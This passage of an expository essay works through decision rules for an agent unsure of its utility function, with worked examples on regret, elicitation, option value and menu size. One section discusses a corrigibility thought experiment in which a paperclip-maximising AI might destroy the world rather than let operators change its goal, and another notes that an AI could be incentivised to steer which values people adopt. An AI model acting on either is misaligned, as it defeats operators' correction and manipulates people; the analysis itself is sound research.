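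The rules also require different comparisons between candidates. If we consider only the candidates themselves and not mixtures of them, the worst-case, best-case, hope-and-prepare and twofold rules depend only on the order of the scores, including scores in different columns. Squaring every score in the donor's table therefore leaves their results unchanged. It changes the result of Hurwicz's rule, because reserves are then worth 100(1 − α) and the mixed programme 36, so the donor prefers reserves whenever α is below 0.64 rather than 0.4. Hurwicz's rule needs both levels and units to be comparable, whereas expected value needs only comparable units. A donor who adopts Hurwicz's rule to avoid choosing credences therefore has to defend more comparisons between nature and health than expected value would require.

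## Choosing between decision rules: unanimity, regret and asking questions

A donor who can't defend any comparison between nature and health can still rely on judgements that both candidate utility functions share. Under the *unanimity* rule, one option is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high under every candidate. This leaves the donor's three grants unranked, because under the two candidates reserves score 10 and 0, clinics 0 and 10, and the mixed programme 6 and 6. But the rule can rank some gambles. A coin toss between reserves and clinics has an expected score of 5 under each candidate, so the mixed programme ranks above it.

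### The multi-utility theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and meet a few other conditions, the agent maximises the expected value of a single utility function. They thought that incomplete preferences would need "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't develop the idea. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok worked it out by replacing the single utility function with a set of them.

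Their theorem assumes that preferences are transitive and that every lottery is as good as itself. It has two axioms:

- *Independence*: if lottery *p* is at least as good as *q*, this is still true after we mix each of them with a third lottery in the same proportions.
- *Continuity*: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same holds for the lotteries to which the two sequences converge.

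Preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when there is a set *U* of utility functions for which

*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if E*ₚ*(*u*) ≥ E*_q*(*u*) for every *u* in *U*

where E*ₚ*(*u*) is the expected value of *u* under *p*.

With finitely many prizes, the proof is geometric. We can treat a switch from *q* to *p* as a list of changes in the prizes' probabilities. The axioms imply that whether the agent accepts a switch depends only on the direction of these changes, not on their size or on where the agent starts. They also imply that combining two acceptable switches gives another acceptable one. The acceptable changes therefore form a closed convex cone, which is always an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space contains the changes that don't lower the expected value of some utility function, and those functions make up *U*.

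An earlier text also titled *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo, 2002) gives the proof for infinite sets of prizes and explains how far the set *U* is unique. We can multiply any function in the set by a positive number or add a constant to it without changing any comparison. We can also include in the set a weighted average of its functions, because any switch that is acceptable under all of them is also acceptable under their average.

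The same text proves that some single utility function always agrees with the incomplete preferences wherever they rank two lotteries. With finitely many candidates, any average that gives each of them positive weight is such a function. A donor who averages this way therefore never contradicts a unanimous ranking, but someone who saw only the donor's average couldn't work out which comparisons the candidates agreed on.

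Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, gives a reason to doubt independence. Someone has seen 15 draws from an urn, nine of them black, and considers a bet that wins $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white. They might accept this bet but be unable to decide about one with stakes 100,000 times as high. If they value money in proportion to its amount, the small bet is as good as a 1-in-100,000 chance of the large one, so independence requires the same answer to both. Hill suggests that people need more confidence in a belief to act on it when more is at stake. This example is about beliefs, but a donor might similarly rely on a tentative moral view for a small grant and not for a large one.

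### Completing the ranking with caution

Eventually the donor has to choose. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) describes two rankings for an agent in this position. One is incomplete and contains only the preferences the agent could persuade any reasonable person to accept. The other is complete and contains the preferences nobody could persuade the agent to give up. The *Consistency* axiom requires the complete ranking to respect every comparison in the incomplete one. The *Caution* axiom requires the agent to choose a sure outcome over an uncertain option unless the incomplete ranking puts the uncertain option at least as high.

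In their model the agent knows the value of each outcome but has a set of possible probability distributions. They prove that if the incomplete ranking requires every distribution to agree, completing it under consistency and caution gives the worst-case rule over the same set. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, prove the corresponding result for a set of utility functions over money.

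Their rule uses *certainty equivalents*. The certainty equivalent of a lottery under a utility function is the sure sum of money that the function ranks exactly as high as the lottery. Suppose an agent considers an even chance of $10,000 or nothing, and its candidates give certainty equivalents from $3,500 to $4,500. Every candidate prefers the lottery to a sure $3,400, so by consistency the agent does too. At least one candidate prefers a sure $3,600 to the lottery, so by caution the agent takes the $3,600. The same reasoning applies to every other sum, so the lottery is worth exactly $3,500 to the agent. In general, *cautious expected utility* values a lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent:

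*V*(*p*) = the lowest *c*(*p*, *u*) over all *u* in *U*

This avoids comparing one candidate's utilities with another's. Multiplying a candidate's scores by ten or adding 20 to them doesn't change the sum of money that it ranks equal to the lottery.

The rule can also explain a well-known violation of independence. Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between A and B in the table below, and then between C and D. More than half of their 95 subjects chose A and D. No single expected-utility function can produce this pair of choices, because C and D are just one-in-four chances of A and B. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues obtain it with two candidates, *u1*(*x*) = −exp(−0.0002*x*) and *u2*(*x*) = *x* to the power 0.8. These are the certainty equivalents in dollars:

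| Lottery | Under *u1* | Under *u2* | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B: 80% chance of $4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| C: 25% chance of $3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| D: 20% chance of $4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

An agent with only *u1* would choose A and C, and one with only *u2* would choose B and D. The cautious agent judges B by *u1* but judges C and D by *u2*, so it chooses A and D. Many people choose this way, but the rule is awkward as advice. Suppose the agent has a one-in-four chance of being offered the choice between A and B. If it must decide in advance, it will plan to take B, but once the offer arrives it will want A.

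Caution also depends on what counts as a sure outcome. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) extends the rule to bundles of goods. In its example, a person is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2 to her. If she is buying, the worst case is that the mug is worth $1, so she will pay at most $1. If she is selling, the worst case is that she gives up something worth $2, so she asks for at least $2. People often do ask more for a good they own than they would pay to get it. The gap tends to be smaller for familiar goods, as we would expect if it comes from uncertainty about what they are worth.

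The person in this example measures everything in money. Offered $3 or two mugs, she takes the $3, because the mugs might be worth only $2. If she measured everything in mugs instead, the two mugs would be the sure outcome and the $3 might be worth only one and a half mugs, so she would take the mugs. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing money as the unit isn't entirely neutral. A morally uncertain donor could value each grant by the sum of unrestricted money that each candidate ranks equal to it, but would need a reason to measure in money rather than, say, hectares of forest.

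Unanimity doesn't require caution either. Gilboa and colleagues point out that an agent could also complete its ranking by picking one probability distribution from the set and maximising expected utility, which is equally consistent with unanimity. They call the caution axiom extreme. An option might be worth 1 in every state of the world except one, where it is worth slightly less than 0. If the agent can't rule out any probabilities, the axiom requires it to take a sure 0 instead.

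### Minimax regret

The *regret* of an option under a candidate utility function is how far it falls short of the best available option under that candidate. Minimax regret, which Niehans and Savage proposed, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. For an option *x* on a menu *M*, the largest regret is

*R*(*x*, *M*) = the maximum over *u* of (max *u* on *M* − *u*(*x*))

Suppose that option *x* scores −4 under *u1* and 6 under *u2*, and that option *y* scores 0 under both. The worst-case rule picks *y*, because its worst score is 0 and that of *x* is −4. Minimax regret picks *x*, because *x* falls short of *y* by 4 if *u1* is correct, but *y* falls short of *x* by 6 if *u2* is correct.

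Now add an option *z*, which scores 3 under *u1* and −10 under *u2*:

| Option | *u1* | *u2* | Largest regret in {*x*, *y*} | Largest regret in {*x*, *y*, *z*} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | −4 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| *y* | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| *z* | 3 | −10 | | 16 |

The best available score under *u1* rises from 0 to 3. This raises the largest regret of *x* to 7 and leaves that of *y* at 6, so the agent switches from *x* to *y*, although it never chooses *z*. If it were offered only two options, it would pick *x* over *y* and *x* over *z*.

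*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) describes a similar reversal with a delivery robot. The robot has fallen down some stairs with 1,000 cupcakes, and either one or ten of them have broken. Continuing with the delivery is worth 10,000 if one has broken and −10,000 if ten have. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 in both cases. Opening the box to check, and then deciding, is worth 5,001 or −4,999. A robot using minimax regret would check. But if it could also take a gamble with twice the gains and losses of continuing, it would continue instead, even though it wouldn't take the gamble.

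Expected value has no such problem, but its recommendation here depends heavily on the probabilities. If the two cases are equally likely, the robot should check. If it is 51% sure that one cupcake has broken, it should continue, and if it is 51% sure that ten have, it should go back. A robot that has no idea what the probabilities are therefore has some reason to look for a rule that doesn't use them.

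Because the ranking of *x* and *y* depends on *z*, someone who controls the list of options could manipulate the agent by adding options that it will never take. Only some additions would work, since an option that isn't strictly best under any candidate utility function can't raise the best available score and so leaves regret unchanged. The dependence on the menu is a fault for an agent that only wants to do well by its utility function, whichever it is, because the results of choosing *x* or *y* are the same whether or not *z* is available. An agent that also cares about how much it could have achieved has a reason to consider *z*, because *x* wastes more under *u1* than it seemed to before *z* was added.

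The fault is hard to remove, because minimax regret is the worst-case rule applied after subtracting from each column its highest available score. The subtraction sets a zero point for each candidate, so the rule doesn't need to compare levels. An agent that doesn't use the menu to set these points has to set them some other way. It could, for example, always measure shortfalls from 3 under *u1* and 6 under *u2*, whether or not *z* is available. It would then pick *y* in both cases, but it would have to defend those two benchmarks, just as someone who normalises moral theories has to defend a choice of options to normalise over.

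The same approach can rank menus, as long as the benchmarks come from a fixed set that contains all the menus. If the donor will learn which candidate is correct before choosing, the menu of reserves and clinics has a largest shortfall of 0, while the mixed programme alone has a largest shortfall of 4. If the donor has to choose before learning, the first menu's largest shortfall is 10, because the donor may pick the wrong grant.

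Minimax regret also has the advantage over the worst-case rule of satisfying a version of independence. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets its chosen option or a fixed option *h*, which scores 6 under *u1* and −4 under *u2*. Choosing *x* then gives an expected score of 1 under both functions, while choosing *y* gives 3 under *u1* and −2 under *u2*. The worst-case rule switches from *y* to *x*, although the agent's choice makes no difference if the coin gives it *h*. Minimax regret still picks *x*, because the coin toss halves every shortfall, from 4 to 2 for *x* and from 6 to 3 for *y*. Halpern and Leung's comparison of axioms shows the same trade-off in general. The worst-case rule ignores unchosen options but violates independence, minimax regret satisfies independence but depends on unchosen options, and expected value meets both requirements but needs probabilities.

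### What each rule has to compare

The table shows which grant each rule picks when the donor's scores under *u2* are shifted or rescaled, as before. This shows what each rule compares between candidates. Expected value uses equal credences.

| Rule | What it compares across candidates | Original scores | Add 20 to *u2* | Multiply *u2* by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | nothing | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking |
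| Worst case | levels | mixed programme | reserves | mixed programme |
| Best case | levels | reserves or clinics | clinics | clinics |
| Minimax regret | differences | mixed programme | mixed programme | clinics |
| Expected value | differences | mixed programme | mixed programme | clinics |

Adding 20 to every score in the column changes the results of the worst-case and best-case rules. It doesn't change the result of minimax regret, because the column's best score also rises by 20, so each option's regret stays the same.

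Multiplying the column by ten makes the differences under *u2* ten times as large. The largest regrets become 100 for reserves, 10 for clinics and 40 for the mixed programme, so minimax regret switches to clinics, as expected value does. The worst-case rule still picks the mixed programme, but multiplying a column can change its answer too. For example, if reserves scored 1 under *u2* instead of 0, the multiplication would raise their worst case from 1 to 10, above the mixed programme's 6.

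Cautious expected utility isn't in the table because it needs a common yardstick, such as money, and the donor's scores don't include sums of money. Neither change would affect this rule. A donor with no credences and no way to compare levels can still use minimax regret if differences are comparable. If differences aren't comparable either, and there is no common yardstick, the donor can use only unanimity.

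### Asking questions to reduce regret

An agent may be able to avoid much of this by ruling out some candidate utility functions. If the utility function belongs to a person it can reach, it can ask. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) presents a method for software that recommends products using only rough information about users' preferences. Users rarely have the patience to describe their preferences in full, and the software usually doesn't need a full description to make a good recommendation.

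The software starts with upper and lower bounds on the user's utilities, and recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. If this regret is too high, it asks a question that tightens one of the bounds, and then repeats the calculation. Suppose a user's utilities for three laptops, on a scale where the worst imaginable laptop scores 0 and the best scores 10, lie in these ranges:

| Laptop | Lowest utility | Highest utility | Largest regret |
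|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The regret from choosing A is largest, at 3, if A is worth only 4 and B is worth 7. The software recommends A, which is guaranteed to be no more than 3 worse than the best laptop. The worst-case rule would recommend B, which is certain to be worth at least 5 but might be 4 worse than A.

Boutilier and colleagues compare several strategies for choosing the next question. One, *halve largest gap*, is to ask about the widest range. Here that is C's, so the software asks whether C is worth at least 3. Either answer leaves the smallest maximum regret at 3, because that regret depends on A and B.

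*Current solution* considers only the recommended option and the option that would cause the most regret about it, here A and B. A has the wider range, so the software asks whether the user prefers A or a gamble with a 65% chance of the best imaginable laptop and a 35% chance of the worst. Either answer at least halves the regret. If she prefers A, it is worth at least 6.5, and she can lose at most 0.5 by taking it. If she prefers the gamble, A is worth at most 6.5, and the software then recommends B, with a largest regret of 1.5.

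In their experiments, current solution worked much better than halve largest gap, although the latter has the best theoretical guarantees. A third strategy, *optimistic-pessimistic*, worked almost as well as current solution and needed far less computation. It uses the option that would be best if every utility were at its upper bound and the one that would be best if every utility were at its lower bound. With the three laptops these are again A and B, so it leads to the same question about A.

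Real products have too many possible configurations to list; 20 yes-or-no features give more than a million. Boutilier and colleagues therefore assume that the user's utility is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few features. If each term depends on two neighbouring features in a list of 20, there are 19 pairs with four values each, so the software needs bounds on only 76 numbers.

The software finds its recommendation by *constraint generation*. It starts with a few pairs, each made up of a rival configuration and a utility function within the bounds, and finds the configuration with the smallest maximum regret against those pairs. It then searches for the rival and utility function that would cause the most regret about this configuration. If that regret is higher than the maximum found in the first step, the software adds the new pair and repeats both steps. Otherwise it recommends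 the configuration.

The software can also work out when to stop asking questions. If the largest regret is 0.5, no further question can improve the result by more than 0.5, so a question isn't worth asking if answering it is more trouble than that gain is worth. The worst-case rule gives no such limit, because a user who knows only that B is worth at least 5 can't tell how much better another laptop might be.

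### Optimising for the worst remaining candidate

A related method, *preference-robust optimisation*, keeps the worst-case rule but uses questions to narrow down the candidate utility functions. Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2022), in *Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects*, credit Armbruster and Delage with developing it in 2015. Armbruster and Delage begin with all the utility functions that have some general property, such as never assigning lower utility to more money. They then ask the person to choose between pairs of lotteries and discard every function inconsistent with an answer. Finally, they choose the decision with the highest worst-case expected utility over the remaining functions.

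Suppose a person can have either $20 for certain or a 30% chance of $100. We set the utility of $0 at 0 and of $100 at 1, and assume that she likes money and dislikes risk, so each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. The lottery then has an expected utility of 0.3 under every candidate utility function. The $20 has a utility of at least 0.2, and exactly 0.2 if every dollar adds the same amount. The method therefore picks the lottery.

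Now we ask whether she would rather have $30 for certain or a coin toss for $100, and she takes the $30, so the $30 has a utility of at least 0.5. The first $20 adds at least two thirds as much utility as the first $30, so the $20 has a utility of at least 1/3. That is more than 0.3, so this single question about different sums changes the recommendation.

Infinitely many utility functions may fit the person's answers, so the method can't check them one at a time. Armbruster and Delage use the fact that the graph of a risk-averse utility function never rises above any of its tangent lines. They therefore only need to consider the function's value and slope at the relevant sums of money, with linear inequalities to ensure that some risk-averse function has those values and slopes. This turns the search into a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently.

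The initial recommendation depends on how we scaled the candidates. If we set the utility of $20 to 1, instead of the utility of $100, the $20 scores 1 under every candidate while the lottery might score as little as 0.3, so the method picks the $20 without asking anything. Scaling matters because the worst-case rule compares utility levels across candidates, and we made those levels comparable by convention when we fixed the utilities of two sums of money. Cautious expected utility also picks the $20 from the start, because a sufficiently risk-averse candidate would value the lottery at almost nothing. The answer to the question matters more than the convention here, because all three approaches pick the $20 once the question is answered.

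Wu and colleagues show why guessing a single utility function instead can be risky. In their example, a consumer's true preferences give one phone a score of 1.980 and another 1.970. A standard formula fitted to the consumer's preferences gives the phones 1.723 and 1.724, and so ranks the wrong phone first. The loss is tiny here, but the true preferences don't fit the formula, so better estimates of its one parameter might not help.

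Their own method assumes less than expected utility theory does. It requires only that more of each attribute is better, and that if two options both reach some level of value, any blend of them does too. It finds worst-case values for a set of reference options by sorting them and solving a series of linear programs, then uses them to bound the value of any new option. To find the best decision, it tries a level of value, checks whether any decision is guaranteed to reach it, and raises or lowers the level accordingly. In a test on allocating capital, the method performed well as the number of attributes grew.

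Vayanos and colleagues (2020), as described by Wu and colleagues, plan the questions and the final decision together, under either the worst-case rule or minimax regret. The best question depends on which rule is used. In the laptop example, the worst-case rule initially picks B, which guarantees 5. Asking whether A is worth at least 6.5 would raise the guarantee to 6.5 if the answer is yes, but leave it at 5 if the answer is no. Under minimax regret, the same question is useful whichever answer the user gives.

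## Deciding what an open option is worth

With even credence in the two candidate utility functions, the menu {*a*, *b*} of reserves and clinics is worth 10 to a donor who will learn in time which is correct and 5 to one who won't, while the mixed programme *s* is worth 6. Most donors are somewhere in between. If the chance of learning in time is *q*, the menu is worth

10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 5*q*

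This is more than 6 when *q* is above 20%. At 50% the menu is worth 7.5, so the donor could give up to 1.5 to keep both grants open.

Waiting often has a cost of its own. If it costs *c* points whatever the donor finds out, the break-even chance of learning rises to (1 + *c*)/5:

| Cost of waiting | Break-even chance of learning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 100% |

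If delay instead makes either grant 10% less valuable, waiting is worth 0.9 × (5 + 5*q*), and the break-even chance is one in three.

If an adviser is certain to report in time but names the correct candidate only with probability *r*, the menu is worth 10*r*, so the adviser has to be right more than 60% of the time for waiting to be worthwhile. A donor who is already confident has less to gain from waiting. With 90% credence in *u1*, funding reserves today is worth 9, and no discovery can raise that above 10, so waiting is a mistake if the delay loses more than 1 unit of value.

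### Quasi-option value

Economists worked out this kind of calculation for irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, argued that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for delaying such decisions. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the argument in a two-period model. Suppose developing the valley brings 2 in the first period. In the second, a developed valley is worth 10 on one view of what matters and −8 on another, and the planner thinks the two views are equally likely. An undeveloped valley is worth 0.

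- Developing now is worth 2 + 1 = 3, since 10 and −8 average 1.
- Waiting without learning is worth 1, because the planner will develop later anyway.
- Waiting and learning is worth 5, because the planner will develop only if the first view is correct.

A planner who ignores the chance to learn values waiting at 1 and developing at 3, and so develops. Waiting is worth 5 once the planner counts what could be learned. The *quasi-option value* is the 4-point difference between the two values of waiting. Arrow and Fisher treat it as a tax on immediate development that would correct the planner's mistake.

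Quasi-option value can't be negative, but waiting can still be wrong. If development brought 5 in the first period, it would be worth 6 in total, more than waiting, although the quasi-option value would still be 4. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note because another economist had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting. For the donor, the quasi-option value of {*a*, *b*} is 5*q*, whereas the net benefit of waiting is 5*q* − 1 − *c*. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. If the donor is sure to learn, the quasi-option value is 5, but learning improves the donor's prospects by only 4, because a donor who couldn't learn would have taken the option worth 6.

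According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and an opportunity to learn. The argument for waiting can fail even when all three are present.

The argument for keeping options open fails most simply if the agent can learn only by acting. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development, though perhaps only a little of it. They think such cases are less common than they look, because research on, say, the medicinal uses of a forest's plants doesn't require cutting down the forest. Moral uncertainty may more often be like the oil field, since someone unsure how much a vocation would matter to them may have to try it to find out.

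The argument can also fail when the agent chooses between degrees of flexibility. Suppose the donor can give up half a point to have the mixed programme available next year alongside reserves and clinics. A donor who won't learn should do so, because the menu's value rises from 5 to 6, but a donor who is sure to learn should not, because either menu is worth 10. A better prospect of learning can therefore lead the donor to keep fewer options. This can't happen in the valley, because immediate development leaves nothing to decide and so makes later information worthless. It can happen when both choices leave something to decide, because information may then add more to the smaller menu.

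Economists dispute how often this happens in practice. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, note that the original proofs covered only linear benefits or all-or-nothing choices. Later economists gave conditions for the effect to hold in other cases and concluded that it often fails. Narain and colleagues reply that those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that the true exceptions are probably unimportant. But *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that only a restricted class of preferences produces the effect for every kind of signal. Both could be right, since the effect may fail for some signals and still hold for most of the ones people receive, but an agent shouldn't assume that it holds without doing the calculation.

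Uncertain preferences may also give no reason to wait. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, study a society using up a resource such as oil. At some unknown date, people will start to value its consumption more or less than they do now, by a constant factor. If the expected factor is 1, the society should use the oil at the same rate as if tastes would never change. The factor multiplies the value of all later consumption, so learning it doesn't change the best way to spread out what is left. The uncertainty gives a reason to conserve more only if the expected factor is above 1. If people also value the stock itself, as they might value a forest, uncertainty can justify conserving either more or less.

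### Why a wide range of outcomes is not enough

The donor's menu {*a*, *b*} is valuable because each candidate assigns a high value to one of its options. A menu with more variety can still be terrible. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Corrigibility thoughts I*, a post about AI systems that let their operators correct them. An AI that maximises paperclips owns shares in a paperclip company, and its operators may later change it to maximise staples instead. It can lock in its shares (A) or stay free to exchange them for shares in a staple company (B). It can also get slightly more paperclip shares by destroying the staple company and most of the rest of the world (C), or do nearly as much damage but leave a choice for later (D).

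The table shows each as a menu of options, written as (paperclip utility, staple utility). The last three columns assume the agent chooses after learning, and measure regret against the best score on any of the four menus.

| Menu | Options | Worst case | Best case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (100, 0) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | (100, 0), (0, 100) | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | (101, −1,000,000) | −1,000,000 | 101 | 1,000,100 |
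| D | (101, −1,000,000), (0, −999,000) | −999,000 | 101 | 999,100 |

D has the widest range of outcomes, but the worst-case rule and minimax regret both pick B. Expected value also favours B unless the chance of a change to staples is below about one in a million, because D scores 1 point more than B if the AI keeps its goal and 999,100 fewer if it doesn't. The best-case rule accepts D, which ties with C at 101. Foster's ranking doesn't reject D either, because D is one point better than B for paperclips, which leaves the two unranked.

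Armstrong concludes that a general preference for flexibility won't make the AI avoid D, and that the AI has to care about staples at least a little from the start. A commenter on the post adds that caring a little could mean having a small probability of caring a lot, which is how an agent with two candidate utility functions would describe it.

### Measuring how much is open

Researchers who want machines to preserve people's options have often looked for a measure that doesn't require a list of utility functions. The simplest is the number of states a person can reach. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a paper from a research hackathon, raises two objections to this measure. A million new ways to suffer would raise the count without helping anyone. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting each other, small pushes can lead to many futures, but nobody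 can aim for a particular one. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds that a state may stay reachable only because somebody else can bring it about, so a person can lose control while the count stays the same.

*Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about future states. If a person can reliably bring about any one of *k* outcomes, their empowerment is log₂ *k* bits. Unpredictable effects carry no such information, so chaos no longer inflates the measure, but useless options still do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three time steps. One machine gives the person a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or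 none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. A second machine lets the person attain any one of the goals at any step, or none at all, which makes only 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A machine that maximises empowerment would therefore supply the switches.

It isn't enough for outcomes to depend on the person's goal, either. Suppose a person pursues one of two goals through an interface that delivers that goal 90% of the time and the other goal 10% of the time. If someone swaps the interface's outputs, an observer can still infer the person's goal from the outcome just as well, but the person attains it only 10% of the time.

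Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore start from goals. For each possible goal, they take the probability *C* that the person would attain it if they pursued it, discounted for delay, and define the person's power as

log₂ of the sum of *C* to the power ζ over all possible goals

When ζ is above 1, two certain outcomes count for more than four that each have a 50% chance. Power for the machine with the switches is 0 bits if the current state satisfies one of the goals, and has no lower limit if it satisfies none. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.58 between empowerment and a measure that rises with power, even though every outcome was a possible goal.

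This still gives equal weight to goals that nobody is likely to have. The hackathon paper instead proposes averaging, over possible utility functions, the expected utility that the person would achieve by trying to maximise each one. This is the formula for a menu's value after learning, except that it uses what the person would achieve rather than the best option available. The paper's example is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around and can easily get them stuck. A helper can push a box into a big room, where a human could then move it to eight places, or into a corridor with only two or three. Counting places favours the room, even though the human's targets are in the corridor. Averaging over utility functions in which the targets matter favours the corridor.

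Averaging again requires probabilities and a common scale. It also gives a machine an incentive to influence which utility function people adopt, since some are easier to satisfy than others. The paper suggests limiting how fast the probabilities can change, which would slow this manipulation but not prevent it. Heitzig and Potham mention a similar average as an extension of their measure, with probabilities over goals that the machine updates as it learns.

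### When fewer options are better

*Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (2026) describes the usual benchmark, in which a person who can evaluate every option without spending time or effort can't do worse with more options. Real choosers can fall short of this benchmark in several ways.

An agent may prefer fewer options because it expects to be tempted. In a model by Gul and Pesendorfer, an agent has one utility function *u* for what it wants to choose and another, *v*, for what will tempt it. A menu is worth the highest value of *u* + *v* on it, minus the highest value of *v*. Suppose salad has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and cake has *u* = 4 and *v* = 3. Salad alone is worth 10. With both on the menu the diner still picks salad, but the effort of resisting the cake lowers the menu's value to 7. The diner would therefore rather have the cake removed, which is called a *preference for commitment*.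 Flexibility helps if a taste the agent may have later is a candidate for what it should maximise, but hurts if that taste will only get in the way, so an agent that is unsure of its utility function needs to ask which kind of taste it is.

A person may also dislike having to choose between options they can't compare. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, study an agent whose preferences will still be incomplete when it has to choose. Such an agent may prefer {*x*} to {*x*, *y*} and {*y*} to {*x*, *y*}. Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation can't explain this pattern, because in that model a merged menu is never worse than both of its parts. Arlegi and colleagues cite the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz has to decide which of her two children will live.

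An aversion to menus with incomparable options can take two forms. With the *intrinsic* form, any incomparable pair makes a menu worse. With the *instrumental* form, a new option does no harm if something already on the menu is better than it. For example, a vegetarian with the instrumental form who can't rank chicken against turkey doesn't mind seeing both if there is a vegetarian dish, but a second vegetarian dish that she can't compare with the first would bother her. *Flexibility of choice versus reduction of ambiguity* (2012) considers a planner who chooses menus for people like this. Under its axioms, people can compare every pair of options on the best menu, and adding any other option would create a pair they can't compare.

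Foster reached the opposite result, that merging two unranked menus always improves on both, because his agents learn their ranking before they choose. So the donor should ask how likely they are to learn their own ranking in time before treating a hard choice as a burden. The burden also has to matter under the candidate utility functions. If it doesn't, and the donor can drop one grant without any loss, the longer menu is no worse.

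Fear of blame may also lead an agent to prefer fewer options. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* models an agent who expects others to compare the result of its choice with the best result it could have had. The value of a menu to this agent is the average result it expects to achieve, minus *K* times the expected shortfall from the best result. In the paper's example, a physician uses a diagnostic report to choose between two treatments. She achieves 6 on average, while the best choice in hindsight would average 8, so the menu is worth 6 − 2*K*. Adding an experimental treatment raises her average to 6.5 but the hindsight average to 10, so the larger menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5*K*. If *K* is above 1/3, she prefers not to have the experimental treatment available, although her patients would do better on average if she had it.

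The same penalty raises the donor's break-even chance of learning. In hindsight, the better option in {*a*, *b*} is always worth 10, so the set's expected shortfall is 5 − 5*q*, while {*s*} has none. The donor needs a 40% chance of learning at *K* = 1/3 and a 60% chance at *K* = 1. Whether this is a good reason to commit early depends on whose interests count, because blame harms the donor but does nothing for the people the grant is meant to help.

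Finally, people make more mistakes with long menus. Heitzig and Potham work out how many options a machine should offer to someone who wants one of them and, from a menu of *k*, picks it with probability

e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1)

where a higher β means a more reliable chooser. The person's power is then log₂ *k* plus ζ times the logarithm of this probability. The first term rises as the menu gets longer and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best menu size,

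*k* ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

They argue that 2 is a natural value for ζ, which gives these results:

| β | Chance of a correct pick from two options | Best menu size | Chance of a correct pick from that menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 19 | 53% |

The recommended menus are surprisingly long. For a person with β = 3, the best menu has 19 options, even though they would pick the wrong one almost half the time. Both these mistakes and the preference for reliability limit the menu's length. With ζ = 3 the best size falls to 10, and as ζ approaches 1 it grows without limit. If all goals are equally likely and a wrong pick is no worse than getting nothing, each extra option makes the person more likely to get what they want. An expected-value agent should therefore shorten the menu mainly when mistakes do harm or when evaluating options takes effort.

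Evidence from real choosers supports the general idea more than the exact formula. In experiments by Iyengar and Lepper, cited in *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior*, people were less likely to buy a jam when offered 24 than when offered 6, and less satisfied with a chocolate chosen from 30 than with one chosen from 6. *ZeroPoint* (2026), a small AI model that picks from a list, decided correctly 90.5% of the time with 20 options and 68.2% with 150. Fitted to the first figure, the formula would predict about 55% for 150 options, but this comparison is rough because half of the tests had no correct option.

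### Institutions that keep options open

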